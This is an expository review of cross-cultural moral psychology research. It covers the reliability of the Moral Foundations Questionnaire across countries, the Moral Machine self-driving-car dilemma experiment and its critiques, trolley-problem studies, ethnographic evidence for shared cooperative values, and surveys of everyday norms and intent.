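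Doğruyol and colleagues (2019) reached a more favourable verdict in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*, a study of 30 societies which found that the short form did measure five separate concerns. Atari and colleagues criticise the study for comparing Western and non-Western societies as two blocs, which can hide differences within each bloc. Doğruyol and colleagues also found that how closely the items were connected to their foundations differed between the blocs, so even this study doesn't justify comparing average scores. The two studies disagree about whether there are five foundations, but neither supports ranking countries by their scores on the short form.

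The revised questionnaire is clearly better. Its scales are more reliable, and five of the six stay below the usual limit of 25 percent for item parameters that differ between countries. Loyalty is just under the limit, at 24.6 percent. Purity exceeds it, at 39.5 percent, and its item about the body as a temple varies the most. Countries appear to differ most on purity, but its averages are also the least safe to compare. Ireland and Egypt are so far apart on purity that some of the gap is surely real, but its exact size is uncertain.

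Even when a questionnaire passes the test, people in one country may agree more strongly with every statement. This raises all their scores together, and researchers can't distinguish it statistically from greater moral concern. Japan's low scores may reflect the opposite tendency, to agree less strongly.

Researchers are still adapting the new questionnaire to more languages. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) describes a plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people. The researchers will check whether loyalty splits into loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's country, as a recent study elsewhere suggested.

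### The target-group objection

Many items name or suggest something to be loyal to or to obey, and critics say that the choice of these targets raises conservatives' scores relative to liberals'. One loyalty item in the original questionnaire is about showing love for one's country. Liberals might score higher if it were about their labour union instead. Similarly, the word "authority" may bring to mind police officers and priests rather than environmental regulators. On this view, the questionnaire partly measures which groups people like, and liberals and conservatives may value loyalty equally.

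Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, tested this by rewriting the items. They randomly assigned 542 Americans to the original questionnaire or to one in which every item was about liberals, conservatives or middle-class people. For instance, "justice" became justice for people who are liberal. The table shows how many points higher very conservative people scored than very liberal people, according to the fitted slopes. Negative numbers mean liberals scored higher.

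| | Original items | About conservatives | About middle-class people | About liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Loyalty | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Authority | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Purity | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The target clearly affects the scores. When the items were about liberals, liberals scored higher on loyalty, and the differences on authority and purity shrank and were no longer statistically significant. But the objection doesn't fully explain the differences, because conservatives still scored higher on all three binding foundations when the items were about middle-class people, who don't belong to either camp. The gaps on loyalty and authority were then a little over half as large as with the original items, though with about 135 people in each condition this reduction could be due to chance. The target made a significant difference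 for every foundation except care.

Graham and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They excluded items with an obvious connection to party politics, such as gun rights, and used the studies of sermons and taboo trade-offs to check that the pattern didn't depend on one questionnaire. They also conceded that conservatives may care more about some kinds of fairness, and liberals more about some kinds of purity. A defender could add that rewriting an item can change what it measures. Voelkel and Brandt acknowledge that their rewritten loyalty items may have measured how much people liked liberals or conservatives rather than how much they valued loyalty.

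The revised questionnaire still has this problem. Three of its six loyalty items mention the respondent's country, and these are by far the most closely connected to the overall loyalty score. An item about loyalty among members of a sports team hardly counts towards that score, with a loading of 0.10 compared with 0.83 for being upset by people who have no loyalty to their country. The scale mostly measures patriotism, so a trade unionist or a devoted friend who isn't patriotic will score low on it.

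### From scores to verdicts

When people rate how relevant harm is to their moral thinking, they are giving what Graham and colleagues describe as theories about themselves, which may not match how they actually judge. In Voelkel and Brandt's second experiment, 416 people read short descriptions of wrongful acts, such as a student calling her professor a fool, and rated how wrong each act was. In the original versions of the descriptions, which avoid politics, conservatives still judged violations of the binding foundations more harshly than liberals did. But liberals judged cruelty no more harshly than conservatives did, and conservatives judged cheating slightly more harshly. The claim that liberals care more about harm and fairness is therefore based largely on what people report about their principles, and their ratings of these acts didn't show the same difference.

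Foundation scores do predict some verdicts. Atari and colleagues cite research in which the scores helped to predict Americans' positions on culture-war issues, even among people of the same political identity, age, gender and religious attendance. National purity averages also tend to be higher where Pew found that more people condemn homosexuality. Nigeria averages 3.80 on purity and 96 percent of its people condemn homosexuality, while Kenya averages 3.58 and 80 percent do. Argentina, Japan and Mexico average between 2.60 and 2.81, and between 19 and 24 percent of their people condemn it. This pattern is less impressive because one purity item is about admiring virginity until marriage, which is already a view about sexual conduct.

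The same scores would give the wrong answer on abortion, which most Argentines and Mexicans condemn despite their low purity averages. Their care scores don't help either, as they're close to New Zealand's, and in any case concern for the vulnerable could lead someone to side with the fetus or with the woman. (Some psychologists argue that all moral judgments come down to perceived harm, and that people differ over who or what can be harmed.)

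A foundation score also leaves out the local rules that, according to moral foundations theory, each culture must supply. Brahmins and Baptists might have identical purity scores and still condemn different acts. Researchers now give these questionnaires to language models too, but even if a model matched the Nigerian average on all six foundations, its scores wouldn't show whether it should call drinking alcohol wrong. Nigeria's Muslims and Christians mostly disagree on that question.

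## The Moral Machine and other dilemma experiments

Dilemma experiments make participants choose between two harms rather than describe their principles, and researchers infer from many choices what mattered to participants. The largest is the Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on which visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions made between June 2016 and December 2017 by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

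### What players see

Two pictures show what happens if the car stays on course and if it swerves. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The player clicks on the outcome they prefer. They can read a written description first, but they can't abstain or leave the outcome to chance.

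The website varies nine attributes. Six describe the characters: species (human or pet), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car must swerve to spare them. Each session has 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six character attributes and one completely random. The other three attributes vary at random throughout.

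In the main analysis, "higher status" means a business executive and "lower status" means a homeless person. An age dilemma can set children against adults, adults against the elderly, or children against the elderly. In dilemmas about number, the larger group contains the same characters as the smaller one plus one to four others, so players don't have to choose between one child and several elderly people in these dilemmas.

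### How to read an AMCE

The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is how much one attribute changes the chance that players spare a character. For age it is

AMCE = share of younger groups that players spare − share of older groups that players spare,

averaged over all combinations of the other attributes. Awad and colleagues found an AMCE of 0.49 for age. This doesn't mean that 49 percent of people favour the young. Every age dilemma sets a younger group against an older one, so the two shares must add up to 1. If players spare the younger group with probability x, then x − (1 − x) = 0.49, and x is 0.745. Players therefore spared the younger group about 75 percent of the time and the older group about 25 percent. The same conversion works for all nine attributes:

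share of choices = (1 + AMCE) ÷ 2.

An AMCE of zero means that players split evenly, and a negative one means that they favour the other side.

Averaging over the other attributes keeps them from distorting the result. Suppose players spare the young 77 percent of the time when that means staying on course and 72 percent when it means swerving. They then spare the old 28 percent of the time when that means staying on course and 23 percent when it means swerving. Being young therefore raises a group's chance of being spared by 49 points, whether sparing it requires staying on course (77 − 28) or swerving (72 − 23). Staying on course raises the chance by 5 points for either age group.

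An AMCE doesn't show how much players disagree. The same value could arise if three quarters of players always spared the young or if every player did so three times out of four. Its size also depends on the experiment's design. Awad and colleagues expect that the effect of age would have halved if half the age dilemmas had compared groups of the same age.

### Which lives players spared

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences, in descending order, for sparing pedestrians crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers. Their weakest preference was for staying on course, with an AMCE of 0.06, which means they chose it 53 percent of the time.

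Nearly half a million players also answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these six characteristics had an effect as large as 0.1 on any preference, and none reversed a preference. For example, both men and women favoured female characters, though women did so more strongly. The most progressive quarter of players and the most conservative quarter preferred the same side on all nine attributes.

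This contrasts sharply with abortion and homosexuality, on which majorities of the two American parties take opposite sides. But the choice of attributes probably explains much of the difference. The 20 characters included doctors, athletes and a criminal, but no immigrants, soldiers or priests, and hardly anyone's politics depends on whether to save a person or a dog.

### Three clusters of countries

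To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 players and calculated nine AMCEs for each. They then converted each AMCE into a z-score, which measures how far a country is from the average country:

z = (country's AMCE − average of all countries' AMCEs) ÷ standard deviation of the countries' AMCEs.

An algorithm started with each country as its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose merger added least to the spread of z-scores within groups. Near the end, three large clusters remained. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and many other Far Eastern countries, along with Muslim countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains most of Latin America, as well as France and some territories once under French rule.

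The preferences for sparing younger people and people of higher status are weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also have a stronger preference than the others for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Western countries have a somewhat stronger preference for keeping the car on course. The preference for sparing pedestrians is about the same in all three clusters, as is the preference for sparing people who cross legally.

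These clusters only roughly resemble the regions of the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. When Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine groups, to match the map's nine regions, 59 percent of countries landed in a group where their own region was the most common. Random assignment would produce a far lower share. Still, the group with the United States, Canada and Britain also included Vietnam, Tunisia and Qatar.

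People in countries that are culturally further from the United States tend to make choices in the Moral Machine that are less like Americans'. Across 72 countries, the rank correlation is 0.49, using a measure of cultural distance that Muthukrishna and colleagues developed from the World Values Survey. This is good evidence that the choices reflect something real about culture, but most of the variation remains unexplained. In a regression on 65 countries, cultural and geographic distance together accounted for 18 percent of the variation in countries' differences from the United States.

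Other correlations are similar in size. Players in individualist countries were more inclined to spare the larger group (0.50) and the young (0.43). Awad and colleagues suggest that collectivist cultures emphasize respect for elders more. Players in countries with a stronger rule of law were more inclined to spare people crossing legally over jaywalkers, but the effect is small. A country one standard deviation higher on the World Bank's rule-of-law index had an AMCE 0.034 higher for this preference, which is less than 2 percentage points of choices.

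### How standardized scores stretch small gaps

Using z-scores for clustering keeps the attributes on which countries vary most, such as species, from dominating the result. But a z-score shows only where a country stands relative to other countries, not which side its people take or by how much. If the standard deviation of countries' AMCEs were 0.02 for staying on course and 0.08 for species, the clustering would treat a difference of 1 percentage point of choices on the first attribute as equal to a difference of 4 points on the second. People in a country with a strongly negative z-score for sparing humans may still spare them in two thirds of dilemmas.

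The unstandardized scores show better how much countries disagree. The table below shows the approximate range of AMCEs among the 130 countries, based on the axes in Awad and colleagues' plots. The last column shows the fixation index, the share of the variation in choices that would lie between two imaginary countries at opposite ends of the range.

| Players prefer to spare | Range of AMCEs | Share of choices | Variation between the two extremes |
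|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65–85% | 5% |
| More characters | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% | 1% |
| The young | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% | 1% |
| People crossing legally | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63–73% | 1% |
| Higher status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60–75% | 3% |
| The fit | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53–63% | 1% |
| Women | 0 to 0.3 | 50–65% | 2% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | 1% |
| Whoever is safe if the car stays on course | 0 to 0.09 | 50–55% | under 1% |

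No country reverses the global preference on the first six attributes. On the other three, the lowest scores are close to zero, so there may be a few slight reversals. Awad and colleagues report that players in "nearly all countries" favoured women, which implies at least one exception, but no country can favour men by much.

The shares in the last column are tiny compared with the 83 percent for Nigerians and Germans on homosexuality. This comparison makes the Moral Machine shares look a little too small, because each player's choices vary as the other attributes in the dilemmas change, and this counts as variation within the country. But chance probably exaggerates the ranges. If a country has a hundred players who each complete one session, they make only 200 choices about age. Sampling error could then move the country's result by about 6 points in either direction, when the whole range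 is only about 10 points. The most extreme results, and any apparent reversals, may be due to small numbers of players.

The Moral Machine's public results page stretches the gaps even further by giving the country with the weakest preference a score of 0.00 and the one with the strongest a score of 1.00. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), which uses these scores to audit robots controlled by language models, lists Japan at 0.00 for sparing more characters, China at 0.21, Mexico at 0.53 and the United States at 0.68. Japan's zero does not mean that its players were indifferent. If the scores run from about 0.4 to 0.6 before rescaling, Japanese players spared the larger group about 70 percent of the time and Americans about 77 percent.

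### When two preferences conflict

Two countries can agree on the direction of all nine preferences and still disagree about a particular crash. In a hypothetical case, one country gives youth a weight of 3 and the number of people spared a weight of 2, while another reverses the weights. Both prefer to spare the young and to spare more people. But if the car must hit either one child or two elderly people, the first country would spare the child and the second would spare the elderly pair.

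*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) reanalyses the Moral Machine data by treating each country as a voter with 24 weights, estimated from its players' choices. In a simulated dilemma, the country prefers whichever outcome has the higher weighted total. The paper then draws 10,000 random dilemmas and counts a country as approving a policy if the policy's choice matches the country's in more than half of the dilemmas on which the country has a strong opinion.

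That test is easy to pass. Two policies could each agree with a country on 51 percent of dilemmas and still contradict each other on as many as 98 percent. The simulated dilemmas are also random combinations of numbers rather than realistic scenes, so we couldn't use how often the policies disagree on them to estimate how often cars would behave differently on real roads.

Countries may differ less than the ranges in the table suggest on whether to save a few younger people or a larger number of older people. Countries that strongly favour the young also tend to strongly favour the larger group (the two AMCEs correlate at 0.65), so the balance between the two preferences could be fairly similar in countries where both are strong and countries where both are weak.

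### Who plays the game?

Players chose to visit the website, and about 70 percent of those who gave their sex were men. Most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. To check whether this skewed the results, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American players to match census data on age, sex, income and education. The order and direction of the preferences stayed the same, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers.

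This is reassuring about the United States, but reweighting can't correct for differences between people who visit such websites and otherwise similar people who don't. The problem is probably worse for comparisons between countries. The site was available in ten languages but not in Urdu, and a young graduate in Pakistan who plays English-language internet games may have more in common with American players than most Pakistanis do with most Americans. If so, the Moral Machine makes countries look more alike than they are.

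Awad and colleagues defend the sample by arguing that it resembles the people most likely to buy driverless cars early. That is a reasonable defence for predicting what customers will accept, but it doesn't help much in learning what a whole population considers right, including the pedestrians these cars could hit.

### What if people can choose equality?

The Moral Machine gives players no way to say that a car should ignore age and sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that this forced choice explains players' apparent preference for treating people unequally. In their first study, they asked 2,352 people from roughly representative American and British samples how self-driving cars should behave. Half had to choose which of two groups the car should kill, such as men or women. The others could also choose to have the car treat the lives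 of both groups equally.

When people had to choose between saving women and saving men, 87.7 percent chose women. When they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 percent did. About 80 percent also chose equal treatment when the choice was between children and elderly people. In another study, 89.9 percent of 993 Americans preferred to allow a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considered people's age, sex and status.

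Bigman and Gray point out that the Moral Machine could have included choices between black and white pedestrians. The results might have revealed a racial bias, but they wouldn't have shown that anyone wanted self-driving cars to act on it.

*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), by the Moral Machine's creators, objects that the wording favoured equality. The word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, the equality option, though the same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering version in their second study, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. It remained high for sex (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7), but 53.1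 percent now preferred to spare people who obey the law.

The reply also reports unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After their 13 dilemmas, 585,531 players used sliders to show how much each attribute should matter, and could place a slider in the middle to treat both sides equally. Equality was the most common answer for sex, fitness, staying on course and pedestrians versus passengers, which all had small AMCEs, but not for species, number, age or crossing legally. The slider answers clearly conflicted with the dilemma choices only on social status, where players had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but mostly set the slider to equality.

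The slider answers are weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because each slider started at a position based on the player's own earlier choices, which may have anchored the answers. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern among players who had moved the slider in question, but those players may still not have moved it far enough to reflect their views.

The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests, since neither set of data gives much support to cars that discriminate by sex, fitness or status. They disagree mainly about age, and the Moral Machine's figures limit how far forced choice can explain that disagreement. A player who ignored age would spare the younger group half of the time, and so contribute nothing to the AMCE. If 80 percent of players had done this, the AMCE could not have exceeded 0.20, even if everyone else had always spared the young, but it was 0.49.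 Unless the players were very different from Bigman and Gray's respondents, many people must endorse equal treatment as a general rule but favour the child when they see a particular crash.

The form of the question also affects the size of a preference. In Bigman and Gray's forced choice, nearly 88 percent of participants would save women, whereas players in the Moral Machine did so less than 70 percent of the time in every country. The groups in Bigman and Gray's question differed only in sex, while those in a Moral Machine scenario could also differ in other ways, such as whether the women were jaywalking.

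Official policy can differ from either kind of answer. In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving ruled that cars must put human life before animal life, as players want, but it also prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age, contrary to what players want. A car that followed the commission would treat a child and a pensioner alike, whereas one that followed German players would spare the child. That difference is larger than any the Moral Machine found between two countries on age. Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons, so we can't tell from their results whether people elsewhere would choose equality as often.

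### Rare crashes and everyday risk

In the Moral Machine, a self-driving car must choose whom to kill and knows the victims' ages, jobs and fates with certainty. Real cars seldom face such a choice and would hardly ever know these things for certain. Awad and colleagues reply that society needs to agree on rules for such cases however rare they are. They concede that the certainty is unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable.

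Newer research has turned to more ordinary decisions. *Morality on the road* (2025) uses low-stakes traffic situations, noting that earlier work concentrated on high-stakes dilemmas. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) studied how nearly 11,000 people in eight countries would distribute risk among road users. For example, a car that moves sideways within its lane can lower the risk to a cyclist while raising it for someone else. Participants had to weigh how likely an accident was against how severe it would be. Their answers were strikingly similar across countries, and even cyclists' answers didn't differ notably from those of other road users.

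Self-driving cars make decisions like this on every journey, so agreement about them matters more for how cars behave than disagreement about unavoidable crashes. But the evidence covers only eight countries, compared with 130 in the Moral Machine, and a shared attitude to traffic risk is little evidence of agreement on other moral questions.

Researchers also give the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far each model's nine AMCEs are from the human ones.

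### Trolley problems around the world

The Moral Machine website also hosted the study in which participants in all 42 countries accepted the sacrifice most in Switch, less in Loop and least in Footbridge, where someone has to push a man to his death. An earlier project in 19 countries found much the same order, though in two small samples acceptance was slightly higher for Loop than for Switch.

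The gap in acceptance between Switch and Loop is small, and it looks more uniform across countries as samples get larger. The gap between Loop and Footbridge is about twice as big, and it differs more clearly among countries with more participants, so chance can't fully explain the variation. Awad and colleagues conclude that culture strongly influences responses to Footbridge. Because average acceptance of Footbridge is so close to half, these differences almost certainly put some national majorities on opposite sides.

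Earlier studies often compared the United States with China or Japan, which can exaggerate the difference between East and West. Americans accept sacrifice much more often than Chinese or Japanese people do, but the United States is among the most accepting Western countries, and China and Japan are among the least accepting Eastern ones. Asian countries also differ widely from one another.

Awad and colleagues link the variation to relational mobility, which is how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones. People who endorse sacrifice in trolley problems seem less trustworthy to others, so people may be reluctant to hold or express such a view where new friends are hard to find. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with acceptance of sacrifice at 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The correlations were even higher within Asia, reaching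 0.95 for Switch, but that figure is based on only six countries. Studies have shown this distrust only in Western societies, so that part of the explanation is still untested in the non-Western societies where it matters most.

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago and colleagues ran tests in 45 countries of two possible reasons why people are reluctant to push the man. One is personal force, where the person acting harms the victim with their own muscles rather than by flipping a switch. The other is intention, where the victim's death is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. Personal force affected judgments in Western, Eastern and Southern countries. This may help explain why Moral Machine players cared so little whether the car stayed on course or swerved, since nobody in those scenarios has to push anyone.

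Bago and colleagues also found that the effect of personal force depends on intention in Western countries, but the evidence from Eastern and Southern countries was inconclusive and changed with the rules for excluding participants. They found no strong association between individualism and people's judgments, although in the Moral Machine, people in individualist countries were clearly more inclined to spare the larger group. The two results are compatible if individualism affects how much people care about the number of lives saved but not how they feel about killing one person to save others. The results might also differ because the samples did, which neither study can rule out.

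## Everyday norms and rules that most societies share

Pollsters mostly ask about acts that people already argue over. All nine acts in Pew's survey of 28,000 people concern sex, family life, drink, drugs or gambling. This is sensible, since a question about murder would only confirm that people disapprove of it. But it means that averages over these acts probably overstate how much people disagree about morality as a whole. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* that large surveys regularly cover abortion and homosexuality, while norms for ordinary behaviour in places such as offices and parks have received less attention.

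Researchers seldom ask whether it is wrong to kill someone unprovoked or to betray a friend, presumably because they expect nearly everyone to say yes. The evidence is thin, but it mostly supports that expectation. Hardly any Democrats or Republicans approve of embezzlement or cruelty to animals, for example. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019), a review of earlier cross-cultural research, describes a study in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated antisocial offences. The study found a "general consensus" on how far each act should be tolerated and how much punishment it deserved.

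The choice of questions can also hide disagreement. People who write questionnaires ask about what is controversial where they live, and no international poll includes a question about whether a son may cut his hair in the days after his father's death. Questions written in rural India might reveal disagreements that Pew's questions miss. Still, polls leave out most of the decisions people everywhere must make about how to treat each other, such as whether to keep a promise or take someone's things, because the answers seem too obvious to ask about.

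### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry and colleagues used anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies, which cover many of these obvious rules, to test a theory they call morality-as-cooperation. It holds that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of living together. They take the list of problems from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's outcome depends on what others do. People can gain by helping relatives, coordinating with a group and trading favours. They can also avoid damaging fights over a resource if one side displays its strength and the other defers, if they divide the resource, or if they leave it with whoever had it first. The theory therefore predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven things: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocity, bravery, respect for superiors, fair division and respect for property.

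The researchers searched the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, for passages about morality in 60 societies, a stratified random sample from six world regions. For each society, the archive has at least 1,200 pages, and a trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers decided whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad, and a third coder who didn't know the hypothesis checked the 1,426 paragraphs that looked relevant.

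Curry and colleagues found 962 moral judgments, 961 of them favourable. The exception was from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk approving of respect for property, so no society condemned any of the seven behaviours overall. The coders often disagreed about whether a paragraph counted, but never about whether it expressed approval or disapproval.

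Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the test to 256 societies. They built a dictionary for each of the seven values, with entries such as "clan" for family and "equal share" for fairness, and counted matches in 9,653 paragraphs that the archive's indexers had labelled as about ethics. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each value appeared.

| | 60 societies, human coders | Same 60, word counts | All 256, word counts |
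|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Bravery (word counts include generosity) | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Respect for superiors | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Fair division | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Respect for property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

The human coders' low figures don't mean that a value was absent. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to have more of the seven values, so some values are missing only because less was recorded about a society. The definition of fair division was also narrow, counting sharing only if it settled or prevented a dispute.

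The word counts, however, are clearly too high. The method flagged 579 paragraphs for family values, but human coders had found family values in only 110 of them. Alfano and colleagues argue that the error should be about the same in the additional societies, because moral words are about as frequent there, so the true figures should resemble those for the original 60. That seems reasonable, but word counts are better evidence of what a paragraph is about than of what people approve of, so the larger study gives the smaller one only modest support.

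The score of 961 out of 962 is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because coders counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and some of the categories have approval built into their names. An anthropologist will rarely report that a society condemns bravery, because people who disapprove of a daring act call it reckless. But a society could easily have condemned deference to elders or favouritism toward relatives, and none of the 60 did. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentions utilitarians who see no special duty to family and anarchists who reject deference. Curry and colleagues reply that such people are outliers, and their evidence supports that.

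Their list of behaviours leaves out much of what people disagree about. The ethnographies also discussed chastity, fidelity, purity and what gods and ancestors expect, but the researchers didn't code these, and national surveys find the largest differences between countries on sex and religion. Pew's list has the opposite problem, because it omits most of what people agree on. Bloom doubts that cooperation can explain sexual morality at all. Curry and colleagues think it might, suggesting for example that people condemn infidelity because it breaks an exchange between partners. But they also expect sexual morals to vary with local conditions, so even if they are right about the shared origin, societies wouldn't all reach the same verdicts.

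### Whose kin, and whose property?

A rule such as "help your kin" doesn't specify who counts as kin, how much help they are due or what to do when helping them hurts someone else. The coders' instructions defined respecting property as not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that punished theft from neighbours and celebrated theft from strangers would meet the definition.

Some societies have accepted certain kinds of theft. In spot checks of the larger archive, Alfano and colleagues found reports that the Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle and that the people of Wogeo, in Oceania, laughed when their young men raided a neighbouring village's gardens. They interpret these as cases of bravery competing with property, but it is equally possible that the rule against theft never covered outsiders. Experiments also suggest that moral rules have limited reach. In *Moral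 parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found that people condemned a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities had approved it.

Bloom suspects that punching a stranger in the face would get you into trouble anywhere in the world, and that disapproval of such harm is more basic to morality than admiration for courage. Curry and colleagues answer that people judge harm by its context, since they approve of punishment and self-defence and may regard some harm to rivals or enemies as neutral. Both could be right, because societies could all condemn unprovoked punches and still disagree, as they do over homicide, about when violence is justified.

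Societies also have to rank the values they share. Curry and colleagues found 18 other passages in which two of the seven values conflicted, half of them between family and group. They couldn't measure how strongly each society held a value or how it resolved conflicts. Their impression was that priorities varied, for example over whether family came before the group and whether to demand revenge or put keeping the peace first.

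The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, gives an example from within one tradition. Confucius said that a son shouldn't report his father for stealing a sheep, but the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both thought that sons owe their fathers loyalty, and presumably both thought stealing was wrong. Similarly, two AI systems could accept all seven values and still give opposite advice to a woman whose brother has been robbing his employer.

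### Kissing in a job interview

Eriksson and colleagues tested agreement in much finer detail. Their survey asked about 15 behaviours, such as eating, flirting, singing and crying, in each of 10 situations, such as a funeral, a library, a bus and a party. Participants rated a random selection of the 150 combinations from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate). The full sample has 25,422 people in 90 societies, but the main results use only the 17,288 people in 71 societies whose data met the deadline set in advance.

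All the societies ranked the 150 combinations similarly, and ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. People also agreed on what was wrong with each behaviour. They were asked what someone who disapproved would object to, and could answer that the behaviour was vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. Kissing in a job interview struck people as vulgar, laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies as senseless. When Eriksson and colleagues split the societies in half by their moral values, the two halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense.

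For this split, Eriksson and colleagues used what they call individualistic morality, the priority people give to the individualizing foundations over the binding ones. They measured it with nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Societies with higher scores were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but relatively stricter about behaviour that was inconsiderate or made no sense in its setting. Eriksson and colleagues attribute the relative strictness about behaviour that made no sense to a habit of treating uncommon behaviour as wrong, which seems to be stronger where people rely less on traditional authorities. When they accounted for how common each behaviour was, the effect of lacking sense almost vanished.

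Each additional point of individualistic morality went with an overall rating 0.28 points higher. Between Ethiopia and Sweden, the predicted difference is

(1.3 + 1.9) × 0.28 ≈ 0.9 points,

or 18 percent of the length of the scale. By comparison, Pakistani and Dutch averages on how justifiable acts such as abortion and homosexuality are lie 57 percent of the scale apart. The societies in the everyday study weren't unusually alike, either. Their individualistic morality correlated at 0.90 with their acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce, so the societies that differ most on the contested acts are the ones whose everyday norms differ by this fairly small amount.

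Gaps on a few of the 150 combinations can be larger than the average, and the study probably missed some of the largest. Local ethics rules required removing the items on kissing from the survey in Saudi Arabia and those on kissing and flirting from the one in Kuwait. The participants were also young, averaging 27 years old, and more than half were students. However, each society's average rating of the contested acts in this study correlated at 0.72 with its average in representative surveys, which suggests that the samples captured a good part of the real differences.

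The result that situations matter more than societies also depends on which situations the researchers chose. Any list that includes both a funeral and a party will produce large variation between situations. If the survey had asked only about behaviour at parties, societies would have accounted for a larger share of the variation. Calling a behaviour inappropriate is also milder than calling it wrong, and few people think singing on a bus makes someone a bad person.

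Everyday norms have also been fairly stable. Twelve of the behaviours appeared in a survey from 2000 to 2003, and the overall pattern hardly changed in the 22 societies with data from both periods. Crying became more acceptable in all 22, by an average of 0.56 points, and listening to music on headphones became more acceptable in nearly all. Flirting and arguing became less acceptable in most. Eriksson and colleagues had expected vulgar behaviour to become more acceptable as concern about purity declined, but it became less acceptable. They suggest that people now see vulgarity as inconsiderate.

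### Does it matter whether he meant to?

People who agree that an act is wrong may still disagree about how much to blame someone who did it by accident. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. Participants heard stories in which a man took someone else's bag, poisoned a well, hit someone or ate a forbidden food. Some heard that he did it on purpose or had a motive, and others that it was an accident or that he had a reason not to do it. They then rated how bad the act was, how much he should be punished and how it would affect his reputation.

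Across all ten societies, intent multiplied the odds of a judgment one step harsher by about five. If an accident had a 50 percent chance of drawing the harsher judgment, the same act done on purpose would have an 83 percent chance. Intent mattered most for theft, where it multiplied the odds by 20, and least for the food taboo, where it multiplied them by only 1.5. The effect was largest in the two Western societies. Intent made no significant difference overall among Himba herders in Namibia or on Yasawa Island in Fiji.

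With only about 32 people per society, an insignificant result doesn't show that the Himba ignore intentions. Barrett led the original study, but he and Saxe argue against that reading in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021). They point out that societies differed about twice as much in how they judged the four stories as in how much they cared about intent in general. Every society also accepted some excuses for hitting someone, such as self-defence or needing to get past him to put out a fire. They think people everywhere consider intentions in some contexts but not others, and that those contexts vary by society.

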